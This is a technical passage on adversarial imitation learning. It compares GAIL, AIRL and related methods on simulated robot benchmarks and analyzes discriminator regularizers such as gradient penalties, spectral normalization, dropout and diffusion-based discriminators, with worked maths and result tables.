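A badly implemented baseline makes any new method look good. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, responded with an open-source library of seven algorithms, among them behavioral cloning, DAgger, GAIL and AIRL. Automated tests cover 98% of the code. They also benchmarked the algorithms with five random seeds per task, because code can be free of obvious bugs and still perform poorly on account of a small detail. These are the mean returns:

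| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 294 | 2,643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 276 | 722 |
| Behavioral cloning | 1,953 | 3,446 | 2,243 | 283 | 2,512 |
| DAgger | 2,321 | 4,172 | 442 | 289 | 2,669 |

GAIL closes at least 88% of the gap between the random policy and the expert on every task, and cloning closes at least 84%. GAIL's lead over cloning is much smaller here than in Ho and Ermon's Walker experiments with few demonstrations. AIRL nearly fails on the Ant and does poorly on the Walker, even though its training code differs from GAIL's only in the discriminator. Gleave and colleagues note that the original AIRL experiments used a custom version of the Ant and did not include the Walker, so the method may not suit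 these tasks.

Every episode in the benchmark has the same length, unlike in much earlier work. In the standard Walker task, an episode ends when the robot falls. Suppose the learned reward were a constant 0.69 per step, which carries no information about the expert. A robot that stays up for 1,000 steps would collect 690 and one that falls after 50 steps about 35, so the policy would still learn not to fall. The documentation of *imitation* warns that learning the sign of the reward is enough to solve some popular tasks with early endings. It cites an experiment in which GAIL reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations.

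Early endings therefore distort comparisons. On tasks where longer episodes are better, methods with mostly positive rewards look good and methods with mostly negative rewards look bad. Cloning learns from single transitions and doesn't get this benefit, which may explain part of GAIL's advantage over cloning in older results. By default, the library doesn't allow GAIL or AIRL training when episode lengths vary. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but if the goal is only a working robot, an ending that signals failure is useful information, as long as any resulting improvement isn't attributed to the discriminator.

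### Does implementation matter more than the algorithm?

In the main sweep, normalization mattered more than the choice among the reasonable algorithms that remained after PPO and the worst reward formula had been dropped. The normalization results are the best-known support for the view that implementation details matter more than the algorithm, but they support only this narrower claim.

Interactions between settings provide stronger support. Chirra and colleagues compared GAIL with DAIL, which differs only in its reward formula, while changing the discriminator's regularizer. They used three MinAtar games, which are small versions of Atari games. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 (a random policy) to 1 (the expert).

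| Regularizer | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Whether DAIL's formula outperforms GAIL's depends on the regularizer. It more than doubles performance with spectral normalization but lowers it with the entropy bonus. Changing only the regularizer moves GAIL's score from 0.32 to 0.85, a wider range than the difference between the two formulas under any single regularizer. Chirra and colleagues developed DAIL on one of the three games, so its overall advantage may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

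Off-policy learning is the clearest evidence that algorithmic choices also matter. PPO needed far more interaction than any of the three off-policy algorithms that Orsini and colleagues tested. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AIRL also learned faster and scored higher with SAC than with PPO on four MuJoCo tasks with five seeds. Learning a model of the environment can reduce interaction further. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), a model-based method needed about 60,000 to 120,000 steps, compared with 210,000 to 320,000 for a model-free alternative. The choice of discriminator matters too. Including the policy's action probability, as AIRL does, significantly hurt performance in Orsini and colleagues' wide sweep, mainly in combination with SAC.

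Knowing that a system is called GAIL or AIRL is little help in predicting how well it will work, because the name leaves open most of the settings that matter. However, how much interaction a system needs depends heavily on whether it can reuse old data, as off-policy methods do. It makes sense to decide this first, based on how hard new data is to collect. On a physical robot, the choice may determine whether a project is feasible. In the Klask simulator of Sohm and colleagues, 20 million steps of PPO take about 12 minutes on one graphics card, so off-policy learning loses most of its advantage. After that, the settings most worth working on are normalization, the discount factor, and the regularizer together with the discriminator's learning rate.

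### Beyond simulated locomotion

Most of these numbers come from simulated robots that run forward, have about ten to a few hundred inputs, and imitate an expert that is itself a trained network. Even within the study by Orsini and colleagues, some conclusions differ between tasks. Computing the critic's targets from several steps of reward helped with the Adroit hand but hurt on the locomotion tasks. Regularization mattered more on Humanoid and Adroit than on the easier locomotion tasks.

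The MinAtar results differ even more. Spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall in the sweep by Orsini and colleagues, but with settings from that sweep, it gave GAIL its lowest score on MinAtar. Chirra and colleagues also had to give up fixed-length episodes on MinAtar because performance fell significantly. The AIRL reward was slightly better than GAIL's on locomotion but did poorly on MinAtar, probably because its mostly negative values encourage the policy to end the game early. The exponential reward formula, which Orsini and colleagues dropped after their wide sweep, failed on both kinds of task.

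Even the advice about cloning needs care in Klask, which adds physical contact and an opponent. Sohm and colleagues trained clones on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of expert play, with five seeds for each amount. With more data, the clones predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data, and the share of variance explained rose from 44% to 67%. In games, however, all the clones stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert, and 60 times as much data brought no measurable gain. Sohm and colleagues think compounding errors are responsible, but they have not separated these from the effect of playing against an opponent.

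## Smoothing the reward with gradient penalties and spectral normalization

Gradient penalties and spectral normalization work against the narrow reward peaks of a memorizing discriminator by limiting how steeply its output can change. The limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant k if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ k‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. For a differentiable function, this means that the length of the gradient never exceeds k. Here x is the state and action joined into one vector, which has 23 numbers for the Walker. If D has a Lipschitz constant of 1, it can't fall from 0.99 to 0.01 over a distance shorter than 0.98.

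### The gradient penalty

A gradient penalty adds this term to the discriminator's cross-entropy loss:

λ × the average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)².

Here ∇f(x̂) is the gradient of the discriminator with respect to its input, not its weights, at a sample point x̂. The target norm is k, and the penalty's weight is λ. For example, a linear discriminator with logit 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ has gradient (2, 2, 1) at every point, with norm 3. With k = 1 and λ = 10, the penalty is 10 × (3 − 1)² = 40. A discriminator that only guesses has a cross-entropy loss of about 1.4, so the penalty dominates the loss until the gradient norm falls.

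One discriminator update goes as follows.

1. Draw equally many expert pairs and policy pairs, and match them up at random.
2. For each match, draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute x̂ = u·x_E + (1 − u)·x_π, a random point on the line between the expert pair x_E and the policy pair x_π.
3. Use automatic differentiation to get the gradient of the discriminator's output at x̂, and keep the computation graph of this gradient.
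4. Add the averaged penalty to the cross-entropy loss and update the weights.

The graph in step 3 is easy to forget. The weight update has to differentiate a penalty that already contains a derivative, and if the software treats the gradient as a constant, the penalty appears in the logs but has no effect on the weights.

The one-sided version replaces the squared term with max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)², so it penalizes only slopes above the target. For a slope of 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 under the two-sided version above and zero under the one-sided version. Blondé and colleagues found little difference between the two, which suggests that an upper limit on the slope was enough for their system.

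The formula of Blondé and colleagues penalizes the gradient of the probability D, while Orsini and colleagues penalized the gradient of the logit. The gradient of D is D(1 − D) times the gradient of the logit, and D(1 − D) is at most 1/4, so for the linear discriminator above, D has a slope of at most 0.75. A one-sided penalty on this slope would be zero, while a two-sided penalty would make it steeper.

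Penalizing the slope of the logit instead of the slope of D also gives firmer control of the reward. The slope of the GAIL reward −log(1 − D) equals the slope of D divided by 1 − D, so at D = 0.99 it is 100 times the slope of D. The reward's slope also equals D times the logit's slope, so it never exceeds the logit's slope. Blondé and colleagues argue that D rarely gets close to 1 on policy data, so limiting its slope is enough in practice. However, D got very close to 1 in several of Wang and colleagues' deterministic runs.

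The best target and weight also varied. Blondé and colleagues settled on a target of 1 and a weight of 10. With a target of 0, which penalizes any slope, their agent learned poorly unless the weight was very small. Orsini and colleagues got the best overall results with a weight of 1. A target of 1 was slightly better in most of their environments, but 0 was significantly better for the hammer task with human demonstrations. Anyone who copies these numbers should check whether the code penalizes D or the logit.

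### Where to evaluate the penalty

The penalty acts only at the points where the code evaluates it. The interpolated points in step 2 come from work on image generation, where in theory the ideal discriminator of a Wasserstein GAN has a slope of 1 along the interpolation lines. Blondé and colleagues compared these points with two alternatives that add Gaussian noise of variance 10 to either expert pairs or policy pairs. All three versions helped in almost every environment. Interpolation did best on the four harder tasks, while the noise versions became unstable on Walker and Half-Cheetah after reaching their peak.

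Their explanation is that interpolated points close in on the region between policy and expert as the policy improves, while the noise stays the same size. In the Walker's 23 dimensions, the noise moves a point by about √230, or 15, which is large for a benchmark that usually clips each observation to between −5 and 5. But they report only this noise level, so the experiment doesn't rule out that smaller noise would work as well as interpolation.

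### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization limits the reward's slope by rescaling the network's weights, so it needs no sample points or penalty coefficient. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The largest singular value of W, σ, is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Spectral normalization replaces W with W/σ, so the multiplication cannot lengthen any vector.

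The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns (1, 0) into (3, 4), which is 5 times as long. It turns (1, 1) into (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long, and it stretches no vector by a larger factor. So its spectral norm σ is 6.71, and dividing the matrix by σ gives the normalized matrix, with rows (0.45, 0) and (0.60, 0.75).

Power iteration finds σ without a full decomposition of the matrix. It starts with any vector v of length 1, rescales Wv to length 1 to get u, then rescales Wᵀu to length 1 to get a new v, and repeats. The lengths before rescaling approach σ. With v = (1, 0) as the starting vector, the first four lengths are 5, 6.40, 6.67 and 6.70. Weights change little from one update to the next, so implementations usually keep the vectors and run a single iteration per update. They differentiate through σ = uᵀWv, treating u and v as constants.

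The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply. If one layer stretches vectors by at most 6.71 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 13.4. Common activation functions such as ReLU and tanh have slopes of at most 1, so they do not increase this bound. With every layer normalized, the logit has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and D has one of at most 1/4.

The true Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than the product of the layers' spectral norms, because one layer may discard the direction that the previous layer preserves. A first layer with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), followed by output weights (0, 1), has a slope of 0.1 even though both layers have σ = 1. A normalized discriminator can therefore be flatter than intended. Multiplying its logit by a constant c > 1 raises the limit on its slope from 1 to c.

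Spectral normalization takes much less compute than the gradient penalty. The penalty needs an extra forward pass at the interpolated points, a backward pass for the input gradient, and then differentiation through both. By a rough count of multiplications, this can double the compute for a discriminator update. One power iteration for spectral normalization takes about as much compute as passing two more samples through the network, or less than 1% of an update with 256 expert and 256 policy pairs. For a discriminator with a few thousand weights, neither method's added compute matters much, because the critic is far larger. It matters more with image inputs, where Blondé and colleagues note the added compute of both methods.

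### From a smooth reward to a smooth Q-function

In off-policy learning, peaks in the reward do their damage by passing into the Q-function, which the policy then climbs. A smooth reward doesn't guarantee a smooth Q-function, since Q also depends on where an action leads. Blondé and colleagues derived conditions under which it does. They assume that the next state is a deterministic, differentiable function of the current state and action, and that the policy is a deterministic, differentiable function of the state. Let δ, A and B be upper limits on the slopes of the reward, the dynamics and the policy. Their result is that the Lipschitz constant of Q is at most

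δ / √(1 − γ²C), with C = A² max(1, B²),

provided that γ²C is less than 1.

This bound is too small. If the state s never changes, the policy is constant and the reward is δs, then A = 1, B = 0 and Q = δs/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the slope of Q is 100δ, but the bound is only 7.1δ. The error is in a step of the proof that bounds the squared length of a sum of gradients by the sum of their squared lengths, which fails when the gradients point the same way.

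A correct bound follows from tracking a small disturbance. If the current state-action pair shifts by ε, the next state shifts by at most Aε and the next action by at most ABε. The next pair therefore shifts by at most Lε, where L = A√(1 + B²). After k steps the shift is at most Lᵏε, which changes the reward by at most δLᵏε. Adding up the discounted changes gives a Lipschitz constant for Q of at most

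δ(1 + γL + γ²L² + …) = δ / (1 − γL), if γL < 1.

With A = 0.8, B = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 8.7δ. If A rises to 1, γL is 1.107, so the infinite sum diverges. For an episode with 100 steps left, the bound is finite but about 240,000δ. Blondé and colleagues call this growth "compounding variations".

The condition γL < 1 requires disturbances to shrink at nearly every step, or at least to grow more slowly than discounting reduces them. A walking robot is unlikely to satisfy it, because joint angles carry over almost unchanged from one step to the next, a small lean grows as the robot tips over, and foot contacts change its motion abruptly. When the condition fails, the Q-function may still be smooth, but the result no longer guarantees it. The result also applies to the exact Q-function for a fixed reward, which a critic network only approximates.

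Even so, both bounds are proportional to δ, so halving the limit on the reward's slope halves the limit on Q's. Blondé and colleagues also smoothed Q directly with target policy smoothing, which adds noise to the next action in the critic's target and so evens out Q across similar actions. In their experiments, the agent still needed the gradient penalty.

### The ablations of Blondé and colleagues

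These experiments used off-policy GAIL with a deterministic policy, five random seeds per setting, and 12 or 48 hours of computing per run. Without a gradient penalty, the agent collected hardly any reward. Spectral normalization alone improved this slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably more, but the agent's returns remained far below the experts' returns of 4,112 on Hopper, 6,046 on Walker, 7,613 on Half-Cheetah and 6,689 on Ant. With the gradient penalty, the agent came close to expert level, and label smoothing then added almost nothing. The penalty made a substantial difference on every task except the easiest.

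Blondé and colleagues also measured the slope of D at the pairs the policy visited. Their score is 1 where the slope is at most 1, and falls to 0.37 at a slope of 2 and 0.02 at a slope of 3.

| Penalty | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | near 0 |
| At noisy expert or policy pairs | 10 | 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the task |
| At interpolated points | 0.001 | mostly near 0 |
| At interpolated points | 1 | at or close to 1 |
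| At interpolated points | 10 | 1 |

Settings with higher scores also had higher returns. This fits the idea that a smooth reward helps, but the penalty changed both scores and returns, so the correlation can't show that the slope itself raised returns.

The agent did badly with spectral normalization, even though a fully normalized discriminator keeps the slope of D below 1/4 everywhere and would score a perfect 1. Limiting the slope was therefore not enough for the agent to do well in this system. The limit may have been too tight, since the gradient penalty allows slopes four times as steep.

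It is also unclear which runs used spectral normalization. The paper's appendix lists it as on by default, which would mean the penalty runs combined it with the gradient penalty. But the slopes measured without a penalty are too steep for a fully normalized discriminator, so at least those runs probably did not use it.

### Is smoothness necessary?

Blondé and colleagues concluded that a smooth reward is necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance in off-policy GAIL, at least in their computing setting. A year later, Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant without any explicit regularizer. Regularizers helped little or not at all on these four tasks, but they mattered on Humanoid and the Adroit hand tasks.

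The discriminator's learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Blondé and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times the 10⁻⁶ that Orsini and colleagues found best for an unregularized discriminator. Both groups used the Adam optimizer, which moves each weight by at most about the learning rate in one update. A weight therefore needs at least about 2,000 updates to move by 1 at the higher rate, and about a million at the lower one. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such a low rate is itself a form of regularization.

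The two systems differed in other ways too. Orsini and colleagues used a stochastic policy, a smaller discriminator and a replay buffer 30 times as large. They also used the true return to choose the learning rate and observation normalization for each task. This tuning helps an unregularized discriminator more than a regularized one, because the unregularized discriminator is more sensitive to the learning rate.

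In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that the other successful regularizers also make the discriminator smoother. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r at a dropout rate of r. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, also keeps the constant lower. Both effects are plausible, but neither method sets a firm limit on the constant, because training can compensate with larger weights.

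The reply also does not account for the runs without a regularizer. Those runs show that an explicit smoothness penalty isn't necessary on the four easier tasks, but not that a steep reward would have worked. A discriminator that learns so slowly may well have stayed smooth, and Orsini and colleagues did not report its slope. Measuring the gradient norm on policy data in a successful unregularized run would test the broader claim directly.

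For a new system, it makes sense to log that gradient norm from the start. If it is large and the policy isn't learning, the simplest thing to try is lowering the discriminator's learning rate. On tasks as hard as Humanoid, the evidence favors including a regularizer from the beginning. More smoothing isn't always better, though, since GAIL with spectral normalization scored low on MinAtar.

### Choosing the distance

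Both methods measure slope against the straight-line distance between input vectors, so the units of the inputs matter. If preprocessing divides a joint angle by a standard deviation of 0.02 radians, a slope of 1 in the rescaled input is a slope of 50 per radian. This may be why, on the Ant, the best regularizer and the best observation normalization depended on each other.

Rescaling can't fix every case. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall in a maze are close in straight-line distance but may be many steps apart. A smooth reward has to give them similar values, even if just one is only a few steps from the goal.

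*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan et al., 2026) addresses this by learning a distance that reflects how the environment works. Before imitation begins, a random policy collects 10,000 transitions, or 1% of the number used later for training. A network learns from these states, without actions or rewards, to predict how often an agent in state s will visit a state s₊ while trying to reach a goal z. The prediction has the form φ(s)ᵀT(z)ψ(s₊), so it depends on s only through the vector φ(s). States with similar futures should therefore get similar vectors, and points on opposite sides of a wall should get different ones.

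The system then freezes φ and trains a discriminator on φ(s) and φ(s′), where s′ is the next state. It uses the usual gradient penalty, but smoothness now applies to distances between these vectors. The discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and training maximizes its average score on policy data minus its average score on expert data. If the discriminator's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the largest possible gap is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the policy's data would have to move to become the expert's. The policy's reward is the negative of the score, squashed to between 0 and 1.

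Yang and colleagues trained for a million steps with a single expert trajectory that contained states but no actions. The table gives mean scores over five seeds, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the benchmark's reference expert scores 100. CURL and PW-DICE are other methods for learning state vectors, and both train a network to recognize related states.

| State vectors | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Average |
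|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ, as described above | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| PW-DICE | 110.6 | 46.1 | 106.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| CURL | 105.7 | 87.6 | 103.0 | 52.0 | 87.1 |
| None (original states) | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |

About 95% of the gain over the original states comes from the Walker and the Ant. On the other two tasks, straight-line distance was already good enough.

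Mazes are a more direct test of the argument. In a medium-sized maze, the method scored 144.6 with the learned vectors and 117.9 without them. When Yang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the starting state, the version with learned vectors still scored 143.4, but the version without them fell to −17.0 because it could not find its way from unfamiliar starting points. A larger maze showed the same pattern. In a maze where the agent controls a four-legged robot, the learned vectors raised the score from 0.03 to 34.8, but an existing method, SMODICE, reached 44.4.

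The learned vectors did not help other algorithms in the same way. With them, the average score of WDAIL, an earlier Wasserstein method, fell from 89.9 to 53.0 on the four locomotion tasks. GAIL rose from 1.9 to 2.5, but it ran with a library's default settings and was too weak to show how the vectors would affect a well-tuned version. Because WDAIL got worse, the gains probably depend not only on the distance but also on the reinforcement learning algorithm and other details of the system.

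## Other ways to keep the discriminator from overfitting

Gradient penalties and spectral normalization limit the reward's slope. Other remedies shrink the network, alter its training data, change the loss or slow training down. One way to compare them is by how high the discriminator's logit can go on a demonstrated pair that it has learned to recognize and the policy never visits. Plain cross-entropy sets no limit, because the loss −log D keeps falling as D approaches 1.

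### Smaller and noisier networks

Orsini and colleagues got the best results on all tasks with a single hidden layer in the discriminator. The layer's width mattered little unless it was very small, but with human demonstrations, narrower layers did significantly better. A small network can still memorize the expert data, though. With 64 hidden units, the Walker's discriminator has about three weights for each of the 550 expert pairs.

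In the same study, it was important to apply dropout to the inputs as well as the hidden units, and the best rates were 50% and 75%. On the Walker, the discriminator then receives a different half, roughly, of the 23 input numbers in each pass. A pair that is unique in all 23 numbers may look ordinary in 11 or 12, which makes it harder to memorize.

The best weight decay coefficient was 10, whereas 0.01 is common in supervised learning. Training can often compensate for weight decay, but hardly at this strength. Orsini and colleagues used AdamW, in which the loss moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per update, while decay shrinks it by the learning rate times 10w. The two balance at w = 0.1. If all weights in the 64-unit Walker discriminator equal 0.1, its logit has a slope of about 3, so weight decay of 10 also limits the slope. With a coefficient of 0.01, the balance is at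 w = 100, which is too high to limit the slope.

*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng et al., 2018) introduced an information bottleneck that limits how much information the discriminator's internal code can carry about its input. An encoder maps each input to a Gaussian distribution, and the classifier receives only a random sample from it. Training keeps the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between these Gaussians and a standard normal distribution below a chosen limit.

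Suppose the code is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is m for expert pairs and −m for policy pairs. The divergence is m²/2, so a limit of 0.5 allows m to be at most 1. The two bell curves then overlap so much that the best classifier is right only 84% of the time, however different the original inputs are. Narrower Gaussians raise this to about 90% under the same limit. Because the curves still overlap, the policy keeps receiving graded rewards. Peng and colleagues used the method to learn skills such as running, in some cases directly from video, and substantially outperformed earlier adversarial methods. Orsini and colleagues did not include it in their sweep, so we can't say how it compares with dropout or weight decay under equal tuning.

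### A diffusion model as the discriminator

A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the random noise added to a data point. Its error is small on data like its training data and larger on other data. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (DRAIL; Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned such a model into a discriminator by giving it a label as an extra input, 1 for expert and 0 for policy. The discriminator scores a state-action pair in three steps.

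1. Add random noise to the pair.
2. Predict the noise once with each label, and record the squared errors L₁ (expert label) and L₀ (policy label).
3. Use L₀ − L₁ as the logit.

If the errors are 0.4 with the expert label and 1.4 with the policy label, the logit is 1 and D is 0.73. Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy of D, and the logit serves as the reward. Each reward takes two network evaluations, while running the full denoising process would take many more for each of tens of millions of policy samples.

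The added noise probably reduces overfitting because the network never receives a clean state-action pair and can't easily fit a tight boundary around one. Lai and colleagues illustrated the effect with an expert whose actions follow a sine wave. GAIL's discriminator gave high outputs only in a narrow band around the demonstrations, while DRAIL's outputs fell off gradually. They didn't plot a discriminator with a gradient penalty, which might have looked just as smooth.

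Their benchmarks include one, along with *DiffAIL* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method whose diffusion model has no labels. Across six tasks with five seeds each, DRAIL matched or beat the best alternative, and it beat DiffAIL on five of the tasks. The advantage was clearest when test conditions differed from the demonstrations or data was scarce. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block to a target, DRAIL succeeded more than 95% of the time when starting states and targets varied twice as much as in the demonstrations. The next best method, a diffusion model trained by cloning, succeeded 79% of the time. When trained on a tenth of the 20,311 demonstrated transitions, DRAIL stayed above 80% while the other adversarial methods fell below 50%.

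Others have since adopted DRAIL. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) applies it to a robot's state transitions instead of state-action pairs. *Stack more levels* (2026) uses it to make Mario-playing agents more human-like. It adds DRAIL's reward to each agent's original reward for a particular playing style, and uses 50 human trajectories per style.

### Changing the data

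Another option is to add noise to the inputs of an ordinary discriminator. If one expert pair and one policy pair are a distance d apart, and both receive Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the ideal logit at the expert pair is d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.1, this is 50 with σ = 0.01 but 0.5 with σ = 0.1. The noise therefore has to be about as large as the differences that the discriminator should ignore. Orsini and colleagues did not test Gaussian input noise, although dropout on the inputs is closely related.

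Blondé and colleagues smoothed the expert labels by drawing them at random between 0.7 and 1.2. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, this has the same average effect as a fixed label of 0.95. For the isolated demonstrated pair, D then stops at 0.95, which caps the logit at 2.9 and the GAIL reward at 3.0. The reward can still be steep, because D may drop from 0.95 to 0.01 right beside the pair. This may be why label smoothing alone left their agent far below expert level.

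Mixup trains the discriminator on the same kind of blended points as the gradient penalty, u·x_E + (1 − u)·x_π, with u as the label. It sets a target for the discriminator's output at these points, while the gradient penalty sets one for the slope. A point 90% of the way to the expert pair has a target of 0.9, so a sudden jump in the output next to the demonstration raises the loss. Orsini and colleagues drew u from a Beta(α, α) distribution and got the best results with α = 1, which makes u uniform. With α = 0.1, most blends lie close to one of the two original pairs, so the method is nearly ordinary training. Some blends may be physically impossible, such as a posture halfway between standing and lying down.

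### Changing the loss

An entropy bonus adds λ(D log D + (1 − D) log(1 − D)) to the discriminator's loss. This term is lowest at D = 0.5, so it discourages confident outputs. For the isolated demonstrated pair, setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives D × logit = 1/λ. The best λ in the sweep was about 0.03, which caps the logit at 33, too high to be a limit in practice. The largest value tested, 0.3, would cap it at about 3.4.

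Positive-unlabeled learning deals with another weakness of cross-entropy, which treats every policy sample as a negative example even if the policy did exactly what the expert would have done. The alternative is to assume that a share η of the policy's data is already expert-like. Nobody has labeled which samples these are, but one can estimate their contribution from the expert data and subtract it. Orsini and colleagues used this loss:

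η · mean_E[−log D] + max(−β, mean_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · mean_E[−log(1 − D)]).

The subscripts E and π mark averages over expert and policy data, and −β is a floor for the second part.

Suppose half of the policy's samples are good strides, identical to the expert's, and half are falls. The discriminator D outputs 0.9 for strides and 0.1 for falls. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss on the expert data is −log 0.9 = 0.105. The loss is 2.303 on each of the policy's strides and 0.105 on each fall, which averages 1.204. Nearly all of that average comes from the strides, so training lowers D on them until it reaches 2/3. With η = 0.5, the first part of the new loss is 0.053 and the second is 1.204 − 0.5 × 2.303 = 0.053. The new loss no longer penalizes a high D on strides, so D can rise to 1 on them.

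The best η in the sweep was 0.7, which is far too high early in training, when the policy mostly falls. If D is 0.1 on all policy data and 0.9 on the expert's, the second part of the loss is 0.105 − 0.7 × 2.303 = −1.51. Without a floor on this part, the discriminator can lower the loss indefinitely by raising its logits on expert pairs, so memorizing them reduces the loss even more than under cross-entropy. Orsini and colleagues found that the version with a floor did better on locomotion, but the version without one did much better on the Adroit hand tasks. If the policy comes to match the expert, D settles at η instead of 0.5, which matters when reading the training curves.

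### Slowing the discriminator down

A discriminator learning rate of 10⁻⁶ worked best without regularization, with an entropy bonus, and with the positive-unlabeled loss. Lower rates brought no further gain. With the other regularizers, 3 × 10⁻⁵ was best, but the exact value mattered less. The reinforcement learning algorithms did best with learning rates of 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which are 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁶.

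Orsini and colleagues note that the entropy bonus and the positive-unlabeled loss don't act on the network's internals, and suspect that a low learning rate makes up for this. But mixup doesn't act on them either, and it was not very sensitive to the learning rate. The logit limits suggest instead that the entropy bonus and the positive-unlabeled loss, at their best settings, barely restrain a memorizing discriminator, whereas mixup discourages sudden jumps in its output.

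The number of discriminator updates also matters, because Adam limits how far each update can move a weight. Orsini and colleagues made one update per environment step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ a weight could move by about 1 over a million steps. Doubling the number of updates slightly improved results on the Adroit tasks, so fewer updates aren't always better.

### C-GAIL and the control of oscillation

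Luo and colleagues' C-GAIL targets oscillation more than memorization. It adds (k/2)(D − ½)² to the discriminator's loss, averaged over expert and policy data, to pull D toward ½, the value it should have when the policy matches the expert.

They justified the term by analyzing small deviations from that state. Their simplified model covers a single time step and follows each state-action pair separately. Let d be D − ½, let E be the expert's probability of taking the action, and let p be the policy's probability minus E. Without the policy's entropy bonus, and with time rescaled, the equations become

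rate of change of d = −(8E + k)d − 2p,
rate of change of p = 2d.

If the policy takes the action too often, p is positive and D falls. The lower reward then makes the policy take the action less often, and the policy can overshoot. This resembles the cycling xy game, except that the first term damps the motion. For E = 0.05 and k = 0, each swing is 53% as large as the one before. With k = 1, that drops to about 10%. With k = 10, the system no longer oscillates, but it settles more slowly than with k = 1.

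The model is therefore stable even without the penalty, which only makes it settle faster. The published stability conditions are stricter than necessary because of a sign error in the determinant. The analysis also relies on a second control term, which cancels a constant push on the policy. That term requires the expert's action probabilities, which are unknown, so the practical algorithm omits it and has no convergence guarantee.

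Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DAC, an off-policy version of GAIL that normally includes a gradient penalty. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of final returns over five seeds, with four demonstrations.

| Task | DAC | DAC with the C-GAIL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,098 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
| Hopper | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
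| Ant | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| Walker | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

The spread between seeds shrank on every task. Returns also swung less during training, by a factor of about ten on the Ant and more than three on the Walker. On-policy GAIL improved on four of five Atari games and got slightly worse on Seaquest. DiffAIL had been exceeding the expert on Half-Cheetah and the Ant, so adding the penalty lowered its returns there, bringing them closer to the expert's.

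The DAC runs started with a discriminator learning rate of 10⁻³, a thousand times the best rate for an unregularized discriminator in the sweep by Orsini and colleagues. A lower rate might also have removed some of the oscillation. The penalty does little to prevent memorization unless k is large. For k below 2, the logit of the isolated demonstrated pair still grows without limit, while with k = 10, D levels off at 0.65. In tests with on-policy GAIL, k = 0.1, 1 and 10 all reduced oscillation.

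### Two comparisons that disagree

In the sweep by Orsini and colleagues, spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly behind and about equal to each other. These were the best settings:

| Regularizer | Setting | Discriminator learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Largest singular value of 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
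| Gradient penalty | Weight 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dropout | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weight decay | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mixup | α = 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Positive-unlabeled loss | η = 0.7 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Entropy bonus | λ = 0.03 | 10⁻⁶ |
| None | – | 10⁻⁶ |

Random sampling of settings favors regularizers that are easy to tune, but the ranking stayed the same when Orsini and colleagues compared each regularizer at its best settings. The exception was the two tasks with human demonstrations, where the positive-unlabeled loss beat spectral normalization.

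Chirra and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on three MinAtar games, where GAIL averaged 0.85 without a regularizer and 0.32 with spectral normalization. The individual games are more informative than the average:

| Regularizer | Asterix | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
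| Spectral normalization | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The unregularized discriminator leads overall because of its result on Asterix, but the entropy bonus and the gradient penalty both did better on the other two games. Spectral normalization did poorly on all three games, coming last on two and second to last on the third.

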